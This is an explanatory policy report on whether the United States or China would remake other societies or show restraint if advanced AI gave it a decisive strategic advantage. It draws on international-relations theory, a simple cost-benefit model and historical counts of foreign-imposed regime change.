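# What a state would do with a decisive advantage from advanced AI

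## The question and the terms it needs

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can secure the outcomes it prefers against all rivals and keep that position. Some researchers, investors and officials expect very capable artificial intelligence (AI) to give such a lead to the first state that commands it. Only the United States and China have a realistic chance of being first. This report is about what the winner would do next. It might remake other societies to resemble its own, or it might look after its own safety and leave them largely alone. Historians and political scientists have long studied versions of this choice, because empires and great powers have faced it with smaller advantages.

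People now raise the question mostly when arguing for faster AI development. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI because leading would let them shape the rules that govern it. The investor Marc Andreessen wants America to win so that a "much darker Chinese vision" does not displace the American way of life. Senator Ted Cruz expects China, if it wins, to use AI for global surveillance and control. *China Derangement Syndrome* (Panickssery, 2026) collects the Andreessen and Cruz statements and several similar ones.

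Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, split the argument for racing into four claims: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first; the United States can gain it soon enough to justify the cost; and racing remains its best option even accounting for how rivals will react. Advocates mostly defend the fourth claim and assume the other three.

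The argument also depends on a premise about the rival that the list leaves out. A dangerous race is worth running only if losing would be much worse than not racing, and for people outside China, losing would be much worse mainly if Beijing used its victory to remake the rest of the world. An official in Beijing who expects Washington to do this has the same reason to race.

### Takeover, emulation and entrenchment

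Panickssery finds three different fears behind the race statements, and people slide between them without noticing. One is takeover: the winner overthrows and controls other governments, perhaps all of them. Another is emulation, in which the winner becomes so rich and so admired that other countries copy its institutions of their own accord, as many have copied American ones. The last is entrenchment, where the winner makes its own regime impossible to overthrow and does nothing in particular to anybody else's. (The short names are not Panickssery's.)

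These outcomes require very different amounts of power. Taking over a nuclear-armed country would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Entrenchment requires much less, because a government needs only firm control of its own population and enough strength to deter outsiders. Emulation requires wealth and standing but no coercion. The intentions behind these outcomes also differ. Rulers who care most about regime security, meaning the safety of their system from their own people, have an obvious use for entrenchment but may have none for takeover.

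Statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show how the fears get mixed together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and added, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Yet an earlier passage that Panickssery quotes is about entrenchment, in which autocrats repress their own citizens in ways nobody could reverse. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims, and argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, which does not make it a threat to others.

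That is logically correct, but it doesn't settle much, because a government can both repress at home and conquer abroad, and whether autocracies conquer more is an empirical question. *Why States Become Revisionists* (Zhang 2025) reviews research on both sides.

A regime's entrenchment harms outsiders only if they care about the people living under the regime or had hoped to see it fall. As Panickssery describes the second hope, if America wins the race, it can overthrow the Chinese government and install one that shares its values, and if China wins, that chance is gone. In this version of the argument, the United States is the state that intends to change another country's form of government.

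Takeover covers two different policies. A dominant state can demand obedience in foreign affairs and leave a country's parliament, courts and newspapers alone. Or it can pursue ideological imposition, which means using power to change another society's form of government or public beliefs. A state that only wants to be safe might well demand obedience, but it would need a further reason to pursue ideological imposition.

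None of the three terms covers a military advantage that falls short of decisive but makes an imperialist power more confident about seizing territory. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises this case, which resembles many historical conquests.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough to give its holder "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition from a forthcoming work by Coates: the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

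The later wording is better for this question. It leaves open what the holder wants, so a state that wanted only to be left in peace could have a decisive strategic advantage and dominate nobody. It also requires the advantage to last, so an overwhelming lead that rivals will erase in five years does not qualify.

Advocates of racing tend to use looser phrases. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the race argument, writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems hasty, because a state can have robust military superiority over a rival that still has enough nuclear warheads to destroy that state's cities.

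Those warheads are the main reason to doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. To dictate terms to a nuclear power, a state must first reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can bear. If the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker's strike and missile defences together stop 95 per cent of them, 15 still arrive. Patell and Guest mention possible ways to overcome this, such as "wonder weapons" and devastating cyberattacks, but stress that a whole set of demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. They also report Coates's conclusion that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough.

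Imitation is another obstacle. The writer Dan Wang, in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, and recalls that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. AI capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which one laboratory trains its model on the outputs of another's. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases roughly half of that lead.

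In December 2026 no state holds a decisive strategic advantage, though American firms lead Chinese ones by months. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a different index to compare models with freely downloadable weights against closed ones. In his comparison, which appears in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best downloadable model on 3 December was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

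The gap between Chinese and American models seems to be narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's largest data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the biggest American one, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. That gap is shrinking too, but Epoch AI does not expect it to close this decade.

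Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive depends on how much happens in those months. Patell and Guest allow that advantages in AI may compound, so that a small lead grows into a large one. Wang, who considers the follower's position good, makes an exception for an advantage that is decisive immediately. Many advocates of racing count on AI systems that improve their own successors at increasing speed, but Mateusz observes that nobody knows what conditions such self-improvement needs or where it stops. Weapons also take time to build and deploy, however fast a machine designs them. Qian recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead of China would be far enough.

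Mateusz also doubts how much superior power can achieve. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the regime it wanted in all three. These cases are evidence that a state can't remake a society without doing morally unacceptable harm, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't keep itself safe from that society. A state's advantage might therefore be decisive for its own protection but inadequate for converting others.

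The question about use is what a state would do if it did obtain a decisive strategic advantage. The answer matters even if that outcome is unlikely, because governments may act on the fear of it alone. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that expected the United States to threaten its survival might start a preventive war, an attack made now because the enemy will be much stronger later.

### Revisionist and status-quo states

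Scholars of international relations call a state status-quo if it mainly wants to preserve the existing international arrangement, and revisionist if it wants to change the distribution of territory or power, the rules, or forms of government. The distinction comes from Arnold Wolfers. *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order?* (Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont, 2023) sets out the three criteria he used in 1962: whether a state wants to keep or alter the established order, whether it is ready to use force to alter it, and whether it seeks superiority of power or can accept a balance.

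By Wolfers's test, any state that pursues a decisive strategic advantage from AI looks revisionist, because it is by definition seeking superiority, even if it wants superiority only to feel safe. Kustermans and colleagues object more generally that no rule forbids a state to enlarge its economy or, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons, its armed forces, and that a shift in power need not come from any wish to overturn the existing order. They propose transgression as the test instead. Conduct is revisionist when it breaks with the ends or means accepted as legitimate in the international order of the day, and when others see the breach as a threat to that order.

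They distinguish three types of revisionism by whether a state's ends and means are accepted. A competitive revisionist pursues accepted ends by illegitimate means. Their example is Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Great powers still held empires, but Japan had committed itself not to start wars by signing the Kellogg–Briand Pact in 1928. A creative revisionist uses accepted means for new ends. A revolutionary revisionist breaks with both accepted means and accepted ends, as Napoleonic France did when it waged total war and attacked the principle of monarchy on which its neighbours' governments rested.

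Their treatment of democracy promotion shows how much the label "revisionist" depends on the observer. Pressing other states to become democracies is normal behaviour in a liberal order, but creative revisionism in an order where each state runs its own internal affairs. They suggest that from a Chinese or Russian perspective, the true revisionists are countries such as Norway and Canada.

Defining revisionism this way has a drawback when applied to overwhelming power, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to rewrite the rules that determine what counts as a transgression. It could overthrow a dozen governments and still count as defending the status quo under the norms it had just set.

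A simpler remedy is to say each time what a state wants to revise. A state may want to change borders but not rules, or rules but not borders. China contests control of much of the South China Sea while defending the old rule that governments stay out of each other's internal affairs. The United States, for most of the period since 1945, has accepted nearly all existing borders while pressing other countries about how they govern themselves. Calling either state "revisionist" without saying what it wants to revise leaves out what matters for the choice between takeover and restraint, where restraint means deciding not to threaten rivals' survival even when it could. These two states are not unusual. Zhang notes that all states would like a larger share of what there is, and that all can support the existing rules on some issues while changing them on others.

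### Intentions, motives and capabilities

Wanting something is also different from planning to get it. Oriana Skylar Mastro, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2022 article that scholars of China's rise blur intentions with aspirations, motives, preferences and goals. Stanford FSI's *Problems with Revisionism* quotes a definition of intention as "purposefully designing or manipulating means to achieve some end". A leader who would like the whole world to adopt their own system of government has an aspiration. It becomes an intention when officials start assigning budgets and forces to it and setting a timetable. A motive is the reason for the plan, and a capability is what the state could do if it chose, which by itself is not evidence of a plan.

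Mastro then splits intentions into those about outcomes, meaning what a state wants to bring about, and those about process, meaning how it prefers to do so. Mastro thinks that China's intentions toward international institutions are revisionist about outcomes but not about process, while a revolutionary power's are revisionist about both. Mastro uses "revisionist" without implying approval or disapproval. The United States was revisionist after the Second World War, when it set up the network of institutions that China now tries to use for its own benefit. Mastro would rather ask whom a given intention helps or harms, which can vary between issues and even within a single issue such as security.

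How a state intends to pursue its goals is a less reliable guide to what it would do with overwhelming power than the goals themselves. A government may work through committees because it believes in them, or because it would lose too much by using force. A decisive strategic advantage would remove much of that loss.

Stanford FSI reports Mastro's judgement that states' current intentions are largely knowable, but their future ones are less so because states have yet to form them. In early 2025, Mateusz could find no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it even wanted AI that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz also noted that most American advocates of racing argue for getting there first without saying what should come after. Under Mastro's strict definition, the two countries may not yet have any intentions about how to use such an advantage, so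 a forecast has to start from their motives.

Two states with identical plans can have different motives. One might want to disarm a rival because it fears attack, which is a security motive. Another might want to do so for its own sake, even when already safe, which international relations theory calls a greedy motive. Overwhelming power could remove the frightened state's reason to disarm its rival but would leave the greedy state's reason intact.

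## Motives for remaking other societies and how overwhelming power changes them

Writers on expansion usually attribute it to one of five motives: security, greed for resources or territory, ideological mission, regime security or status. International relations theorists would call the second, third and fifth greedy, since a perfectly safe state might still want land, converts or prestige. Regime security is harder to classify as fear or greed, because the rulers' fear is of their own people. Any of the five can lead a state to invade another. Once no rival could resist the state, some of these motives would weaken, and it could act freely on the others.

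### Security

A state that fears attack builds arms and looks for allies. It may also seize a buffer territory, disarm a neighbour or replace a hostile government with a friendlier one. Realist scholars, who explain foreign policy largely by the lack of any authority above states, agree that fear causes much of this behaviour but disagree about when it stops.

Defensive realists, of whom Kenneth Waltz is the best known, think the pursuit of power stops fairly early, while John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, thinks it hardly stops at all. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, lists Mearsheimer's five assumptions and thinks Waltz would find little fault with them: no authority stands above states, great powers have some means of attacking one another, none can be certain what the others intend, survival is their primary goal, and they act rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that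 a great power should take more power whenever it would gain more than it would lose, because nobody can know how much will be enough in the future. Waltz concludes that sensible leaders seek only an "appropriate" amount.

Snyder restates the disagreement between Waltz and Mearsheimer in terms of marginal returns. If security is the probability that nobody will challenge a state's core interests over some reasonable period, each increment of power raises that probability but requires some sacrifice. For Waltz, the increments soon stop being worth the sacrifice, while for Mearsheimer they may become more worthwhile as a state grows, because a state with a marked lead meets less opposition when it seeks more power. The five assumptions they share do not settle the disagreement, which Snyder traces to an unstated sixth about how much security states want. He finds it ironic that two theorists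 of the international system should disagree over something inside the state. Slenzok's *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* surveys other critics who also find flaws in Mearsheimer's deductions, some of whom question the historical evidence as well.

The two schools nearly agree about what happens after a state gains a decisive strategic advantage. If Waltz is right, the state is already about as safe as it can be, so it should stop expanding out of fear. Mearsheimer considers global hegemony almost impossible without "clear-cut nuclear superiority", meaning the ability to devastate rivals without fear of retaliation. A decisive advantage from AI would have to include something similar. A state with that advantage would have the hegemony that Mearsheimer thinks every great power seeks, and would turn to defending it, which would make it a status-quo state with regard to the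 distribution of power.

A state defending its dominant position could still be unpleasant for everyone else. In Mearsheimer's theory, hegemons try to stop any peer from rising, even in regions they do not rule. A state with dominant AI might therefore inspect other countries' data centres indefinitely and destroy the ones it disliked, without being particularly interested in remaking their societies. Great powers in this theory also back off when stronger opponents block them and wait for a better moment, so an offensive realist should expect the most aggressive conduct when the advantage is within reach but not yet secure.

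The main objection to this picture is that fear may grow with power. Jervis (2006), in *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, asked why the United States was trying to change the existing order when it had more to gain from it than any other country. One reason is that a hegemon's interests spread with its power, so it comes to care about disturbances it would once have ignored. Pacifying one frontier creates another further out, as Rome and Victorian Britain found. Small dangers also look larger once the great ones have gone. The attacks of September 2001 killed fewer people than die on American roads in a month, but Americans had no comparable threat to measure them against.

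Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, also draw on Jervis's later work for the point that the more people like the present, the more they worry about the future. They observe that research on revisionism had nearly always assumed that the leading state was satisfied, and had looked for troublemakers only among the states below it. Jervis's later article, *Unipolarity*, concedes that no plausible coalition could threaten a lone great power's core security, but argues that its other values would not be safe and that it might keep expanding.

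This evidence comes from a country whose lead was well short of decisive. Russia could still have destroyed it, and terrorists had just got through its defences. A decisive advantage would remove the danger from Russia and perhaps most of the danger from terrorists. Defensive realists are probably right that safety weakens this motive, but only if leaders are confident that their advantage makes them safe. A government that cannot tell whether its rivals are six months or sixty years behind has a strong reason to cripple them while it can.

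Leaders impose their ideology on other countries for the sake of security when they believe that a country's form of government determines how it behaves abroad. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, then US Secretary of State, saying in 1950, "We cannot be safe except in an environment of freedom." The same belief lay behind American policy after 2001. A determined government can cheat on any agreement about nuclear weapons, so the only sure way to keep them from a hostile ruler is to remove the ruler. That reasoning holds only if inspection is unreliable. If AI allowed a dominant state to watch every reactor and data centre on earth, it could be safe from governments it detested, and the security case for replacing them would be much weaker.

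### Greed for resources or territory

In a passage that Snyder quotes, Waltz puts survival first and says that once its survival is assured, a state can safely seek "such other goals as tranquility, profit and power". Its pursuit of profit or power could harm its neighbours.

Randall Schweller thinks that defensive realists overlook greedy states and, as Zhang reports, complained that they describe a world of all cops and no robbers. He had earlier divided revisionist states into wolves and jackals. Wolves have unlimited aims and expand even at the risk of their own extinction. Jackals have limited aims and may follow a wolf in the hope of gaining a sphere of influence. A decisive advantage would probably change a jackal's conduct more, because a jackal waits until the risk is acceptable, while a wolf attacks whatever the odds.

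Charles Glaser built the distinction between greedy states and security-seekers into a general theory of how states choose their strategies. According to an outline from George Washington University (2012), the choice also depends on how easy it is to attack relative to defending. Great distance and capable nuclear forces favour the defender, so a weaker state can hold off a stronger one.

*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with stronger forces, visible resolve, and economic and political pressure. That advice would be useless against a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because the rest of the world could no longer deter it. A greedy state that had kept the peace for decades out of fear of retaliation would be free to act.

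It is less clear how much a state would gain from conquest. Ikenberry and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they could hardly imagine a plausible argument for large-scale conquest in an age of nuclear weapons and economic globalisation. Mearsheimer disagrees, using two centuries of history to argue that conquest often benefits the conqueror. A decisive advantage would remove the nuclear argument against conquest but not the economic one, that buying things is usually cheaper than seizing them.

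AI would also change what is worth seizing from other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that large numbers of capable AI agents would turn capital into labour, so that a nation's economic power would depend more on its chips than on its population. A conqueror would then have little use for the work of the people it conquered, though it might still want their minerals, chip factories and places to generate electricity. Wanting these things gives it no reason to impose an ideology. A state that wants a mine has to control the mine, and perhaps the ministry that issues export licences, but it does not need to control what local schools teach.

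### Ideological mission

Some states want other societies to live by their principles because they think those principles are right, and their leaders may sincerely believe they are doing those societies a favour. Jervis found this motive in American political culture and in George W. Bush's religious convictions, mixed with the security reasoning already described. The Bush administration was pessimistic about living beside tyrannies, but it expected democracy to thrive wherever outsiders removed the autocrats blocking it, and it saw no need to transform the society first.

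A state with a mission to remake other societies is satisfied only by converting them, however safe it already is, and overwhelming power makes conversion look possible. According to Jervis, the United States wavered during the Cold War between accepting a world of different political systems and regarding the Soviet Union as a danger for as long as it was communist. Ronald Reagan firmly adopted the second position, though perhaps only when it seemed that the Soviet system might fall without a war. If that reading is correct, the ambition grew as it came to seem less dangerous to pursue.

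Failure can end a state's effort to remake other societies. Mearsheimer (2019), in *Realism and Restraint*, considers liberal democracy the best political order but thinks that American attempts to spread it by force of power failed repeatedly. The hope is that a dominant liberal state will learn from such failures, appreciate the strength of nationalism, and leave others alone. Countries do sometimes learn from their mistakes, but they learn this lesson because other people resist and the resistance is expensive. If AI let a dominant state suppress resistance cheaply, its leaders would find the failures less obvious, and the state would lose one of its more reliable reasons for restraint.

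A state's desire to remake other societies also depends on the content of its creed. Some doctrines claim to be true for all mankind, while others belong to a single nation and would lose their meaning if everyone adopted them. Liberalism is universal, but it also values consent and self-government, so a liberal has principled reasons to refuse to impose it. A state that wants to spread its creed may also be satisfied if others copy it voluntarily, which they might do if the country is rich and admired.

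### Regime security

Rulers who fear their own people have reasons to interfere abroad that military strength cannot remove. They may feel threatened by a newspaper run by exiles, a neighbouring country where people who speak the same language elect their government, or a successful revolt on another continent. Such rulers may harass émigrés, press foreign companies and universities to keep quiet, prop up friendly autocrats or undermine a democracy whose success embarrasses them. They want foreign societies to stop causing them trouble at home, but not necessarily to copy their system. That demands less of foreigners, but could still deprive them of a good deal of freedom.

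Military dominance does not directly remove this fear. A government could hold a decisive strategic advantage over every other state and still be afraid of protests in its own capital. It would then have a reason to silence foreign critics, and nobody could stop it. Being safe from other countries would therefore not necessarily make the state gentler, because its rulers could still be in danger at home.

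The same technology might also make the rulers safe. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Delaney, writing in 2025 about a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, argued that such a regime could become less repressive, because rulers need harsh repression only while they fear losing power. If it were common knowledge that nobody could overthrow the government, its leaders would have less to fear from a protest or a dissident's speech. Delaney imagines miniature drones able to incapacitate anyone who attempts serious violence. A state with such drones would have less need to police opinion in advance, and might forbid little beyond violent rebellion. By extension, it could also ignore criticism in foreign newspapers.

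Delaney also gives the best counterargument, which is that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched. Speech that cannot change anything may also be worth little to the speakers. Delaney still expects, with little confidence, that people would have somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today.

No past regime was as secure as the one in this argument, so history is an imperfect guide, but there are other reasons to doubt that such security would soften repression. A dictator may care a lot about the difference between being almost safe and completely safe. A system can also be secure while its leader is not, because colleagues and bodyguards can remove a leader in ways that crowds can't. And if machines do the watching, repression takes rulers almost no effort, so they gain little by giving it up. Delaney has identified a reason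 why repression might soften, but a ruler would still need a positive reason to soften it.

### Status

States also want to rank above other states. Wohlforth, in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, argues that people care strongly about relative status for its own sake, whereas much of the scholarship on great-power conflict assumes they mainly pursue tangible things such as physical safety and prosperity. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, uses a new dataset of wars since 1648 to argue that rising, great and dominant powers have gone to war for standing far more often than for security or material interest. Identifying the main motive for an eighteenth-century war takes a good deal of judgement, so this ranking of motives is less reliable than a simple count would be. It still seriously challenges both schools of realism, which explain the same wars by the search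 for survival.

Trouble tends to arise when a state's rank on one scale does not match its rank on another. Zhang describes the sociologist Johan Galtung's version of this idea, in which a state with a strong army but little past glory has the means to win glory and feels entitled to it. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth's *Status in World Politics* describes related theories in which a country's capabilities grow faster than its prestige, until perhaps only a major war can close the gap.

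A decisive advantage would settle which state is strongest, but its effect on a status-seeking state would depend on whether others recognized that state's standing. In 1999 Wohlforth argued that the American lead was so large that it ended the contest for first place and gave the United States reasons to manage security for everybody, a view that *Unrest Assured* calls benevolent. The winner of an AI race might be less relaxed about its status. It could go from being one of two leading powers to dominating the world within a few years, while prestige usually takes generations to accumulate, so other states might obey it but still see it as an upstart.

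A state that seeks status might use its advantage to demand apologies, ceremonies, changes to maps and a say in how foreign textbooks describe it. It would have less reason to abolish other governments, since it wants their recognition. Coerced admiration is worth little, so such a state should prefer voluntary emulation to takeover. Lebow expects wars among the leading powers to become much rarer because he thinks war no longer serves the motives behind it, including the desire for standing. If conquest now brings contempt, even an unstoppable state has some reason to hold back if it cares about its reputation.

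### How a decisive advantage separates motives

While rivals are strong, all five motives can lead a state to the same policy. Snyder observes that a state expanding for security may be almost impossible to tell from one expanding purely for aggrandisement. Suppose a state succeeds in disarming its main rival, which hands over its nuclear weapons and most powerful AI systems and accepts permanent inspection.

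| Motive | Why the state wanted its rival disarmed | What it would still want afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The rival might attack | Nothing more, if it trusts the inspectors |
| Greed for resources or territory | The rival stood in the way of land or materials | The land or materials |
| Ideological mission | The rival protected a system the state thinks wrong | New institutions and new beliefs |
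| Regime security | The rival sheltered critics and set a tempting example | An end to the criticism and the example |
| Status | The rival disputed its rank | Public deference |

Motives are harder to identify in real cases. The United States was overwhelmingly stronger than Iraq in 2003, and scholars still disagree about why it invaded. Jervis attributes the invasion to a combination of fear, opportunity, ideology and the president's character. Deudney and Ikenberry (2017) reject the widespread view that liberal ideology was to blame, and argue that the war came directly from the pursuit of American primacy. Overwhelming power did not reveal the motive in this case because several motives could have led to the same war. An observer learns something only where one motive would lead a state to stop and another would lead it to carry on. Mistaken beliefs cause further confusion, since a frightened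 government that thinks all dictatorships are dangerous will behave much like one that wants to spread its own political system.

States would also learn the winner's motives too late to do much about them. Glaser (2003) argued in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* that other major powers had mostly not joined forces against the United States partly because they saw it as a benign, security-seeking state. If Europeans had thought it malign, American strength would probably not have deterred them, and a much more unified Europe had the resources to become a second pole. States facing a decisive advantage could not counter the winner this way, whatever they learned about it. They would have to judge its motives beforehand, and structural realism doesn't help much with that because, as Glaser acknowledges, it takes motives as given and needs a further layer of theory to explain where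 they come from.

### When a state would impose its system

Ikenberry and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Gilpin's rule that leading states will try to change the international system if they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Applied to ideological imposition, the rule implies that a state imposes its system on another society when V, the value it puts on that society conforming, is greater than C, the total cost of making it conform, including the harm the state expects from resistance and retaliation.

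A state with a mild preference for conformity might have V = 2, and one with a passionate preference V = 40. These numbers and all those that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured such things. If imposition costs 100, neither state attempts it, and both look tolerant. If the cost falls to 10, only the passionate state acts. If it falls to 1, both act. Falling costs first reveal the difference between a strong preference and a weak one, then hide it again. At very low cost, the important difference is between a state with any preference for conformity and one that is indifferent or values variety.

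Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military superiority. With what they call subnuclear dominance, a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals entirely at the winner's mercy. Subnuclear dominance might be enough against a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on its behalf. A state could therefore be able to impose its will on small countries long before it held a decisive strategic advantage over the other great powers.

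Remaking a conquered society has required soldiers, police, informers and administrators who speak the language, usually for many years. The United States lost patience with this in Afghanistan and Iraq. If AI agents can replace skilled workers, they can replace many of these people, and automated surveillance could find opponents before they organise. Most speculatively, an AI system that taught every child and answered every adult's questions might change a population's beliefs at little cost. But obedience under surveillance is easier to produce than sincere belief, and an occupier may find the two harder to tell apart than it expects.

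Citizens of the dominant state may still object to ruling foreigners, its courts may forbid it, and its leaders may have scruples. Suppose these objections add 5 to the cost, whatever the technology. When the practical cost has fallen to 1, the total is 6, and the state with the mild preference still stays at home. Once no foreign rival can resist, such objections would be the main restraint on the dominant state.

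AI would also make some alternatives to imposition easier. A state that wanted to overthrow a foreign government purely for its own safety might be able to get the same safety more easily through reliable monitoring and missile defence. It should then choose those, even if AI had also made imposition feasible. They would not be a substitute for a state with a mission to remake other societies, because they would leave those societies unchanged.

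Greed for resources is different, because AI might make the winner enormously rich. Economists often assume that an extra unit of wealth matters less to someone who already has a lot. A common model sets the satisfaction from owning x units of output equal to the natural logarithm of x, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Seizing one more unit then adds ln(x + 1) − ln(x), which is about 0.693 for a state that owns one unit and about 0.010, roughly a seventieth as much, for a state that owns 100.

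If seizing the unit involves risk, bloodshed and disgrace that together amount to a loss of 0.05 on the same scale, the poor state still gains by seizing it, but the rich one does not. Abundance has made the rich state peaceful without improving its character, so it would also gain from seizure if AI reduced the loss below about 0.010, for example to 0.005. Whether a rich and unstoppable state would leave other people's property alone therefore depends on whether its desire for more falls faster than the loss it would suffer by taking it.

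Wealth restrains the state only under two conditions. First, the drawbacks of seizure must be things like danger and shame, which do not shrink as the state gets richer. If seizure instead uses up output, say half a unit spent on drones to capture one unit, a state of any size comes out ahead. Second, what remains to be taken must be small compared with what the state already owns. A state with 100 units that could take another 100 would double its wealth and gain 0.693, exactly what the poor state gained from its one.

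The logarithm describes a desire for goods that weakens as a state gets more of them, and most of the other motives do not work this way. A missionary state may value the tenth conversion as highly as the first. A full treasury does not make rulers less afraid of their own people, although they may be able to buy some contentment. The desire for more security can weaken, as Waltz supposed, but it does so when threats diminish, whatever happens to wealth. The rule comparing V with C can accommodate any of these motives if somebody supplies the numbers, but it treats V as fixed, whereas fear changes with events and leaders' aims change over time. Status fits worst because it depends on comparison, so two rivals that each become a hundred times richer gain no status over each other.

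## What dominant states have done with their power

No state has been able to remake a foreign society with as little effort as the easiest examples above assume. But many have been strong enough to overthrow a weaker government, and political scientists have counted how often they did so and tracked what happened to the governments they installed.

### Three counts of imposed regimes

The longest count, by the political scientist John Owen, includes 209 cases between 1510 and 2010, or roughly two every five years (O'Rourke 2018, *Covert Regime Change*). In each case, a state used force to alter or preserve another country's political principles and institutions (Haas 2012, *Review Essay on John M. Owen*), so the total includes rescues of friendly regimes as well as overthrows of hostile ones. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002) presented Owen's earlier version, with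 198 cases between 1555 and 2000. States with several kinds of government did this, many of them repeatedly, and they usually promoted their own institutions. Their targets tended to be strategically important and already unstable.

Most cases fall into three periods: 1520 to 1650, when Catholic and Protestant rulers fought over Europe; 1770 to 1850, when monarchs and republicans did; and 1917 onwards. Haas describes two fears behind the clustering. Rulers worry that a rival creed's success abroad will encourage its supporters at home to revolt, and they expect governments that hold it to be enemies. Converting a foreign government reduces both dangers. Owen found that leaders are most likely to try this when they think security is scarce.

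If states impose their systems on others out of fear, a state that had won a decisive strategic advantage should do so less. Haas partly agrees, arguing that a side confident in its own system has less reason to impose it by force. But the losing side becomes more frightened. Long after liberal Britain had become the most admired model in nineteenth-century Europe, the Russian tsars resisted a badly needed alliance with republican France because they feared its effect on their subjects. After an AI race, the state with the strongest ideological fears might therefore be the least able to act on them.

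But Owen's third period continued after 1991, when the United States no longer had an equal. Either American leaders still felt insecure, as Jervis's account of the Iraq war suggests, or they had a motive besides fear. Owen's 2002 article suggests that great powers impose institutions to expand their influence, and choose the ones most likely to keep their sympathisers in office. A state with overwhelming power might need to do this less, but could do it more easily.

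Alexander Downes counts any removal of a government by a foreign state, whatever institutions follow. O'Rourke reports that Downes and Jonathan Monten found one hundred cases since 1815. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes finds that these operations made civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and did not make conflict between the intervening state and its target less likely. One reason is that a defeated army may scatter into the countryside with its weapons and start an insurgency. Another is that the new ruler has to satisfy both a foreign patron and the local population, who usually want different things.

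According to an essay published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholarly reviews, democracies imposed from abroad have been prone to failure. Replacing an enemy's government after a war often brings peace, but the peace tends to be temporary if the victor merely installs a puppet, because leaders change in both countries and the old quarrels return.

Both counts consist mainly of open interventions. O'Rourke went through declassified American documents to find the secret ones, and required at least three primary documents for each. Between 1947 and 1989 the United States made 64 covert attempts to change a foreign government and six overt ones. These are campaigns, so eight years of plots against Fidel Castro in the 1960s count once. O'Rourke sorts them by aim:

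| Aim | Covert | Overt | Examples of covert targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topple a military rival or split its alliance | 23 | 2 | Ukraine, Poland, North Vietnam |
| Keep a country from joining the rival alliance | 25 | 1 | Italy, Iran, Congo |
| Keep a region politically subordinate | 18 | 3 | Guatemala, Chile, Haiti |

The covert column adds up to 66 because it includes plans for Syria and Grenada that Washington abandoned before carrying them out.

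The locations of American operations followed the course of the Cold War. The United States first intervened in elections in France and Italy, then turned to the Middle East in the early 1950s and to newly independent Africa by the end of that decade. Operations against the Soviet bloc came in two waves, the first starting in the late 1940s and the second in the last decade of the Cold War. Operations in Latin America had an older purpose, because American presidents had claimed a special position in the hemisphere since 1823.

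Only 25 of the 64 covert attempts, or 39 per cent, brought an American-backed government to power. Backing armed dissidents worked in 4 of 35 attempts, while 9 of 13 coups succeeded. American-backed parties won in three-quarters of the 16 cases of election interference, though many of them were already leading in the polls. The United States did best against weak countries, democracies and its own allies. About half of the governments that came to power through these operations later lost it violently, through assassination, coup, revolution or war.

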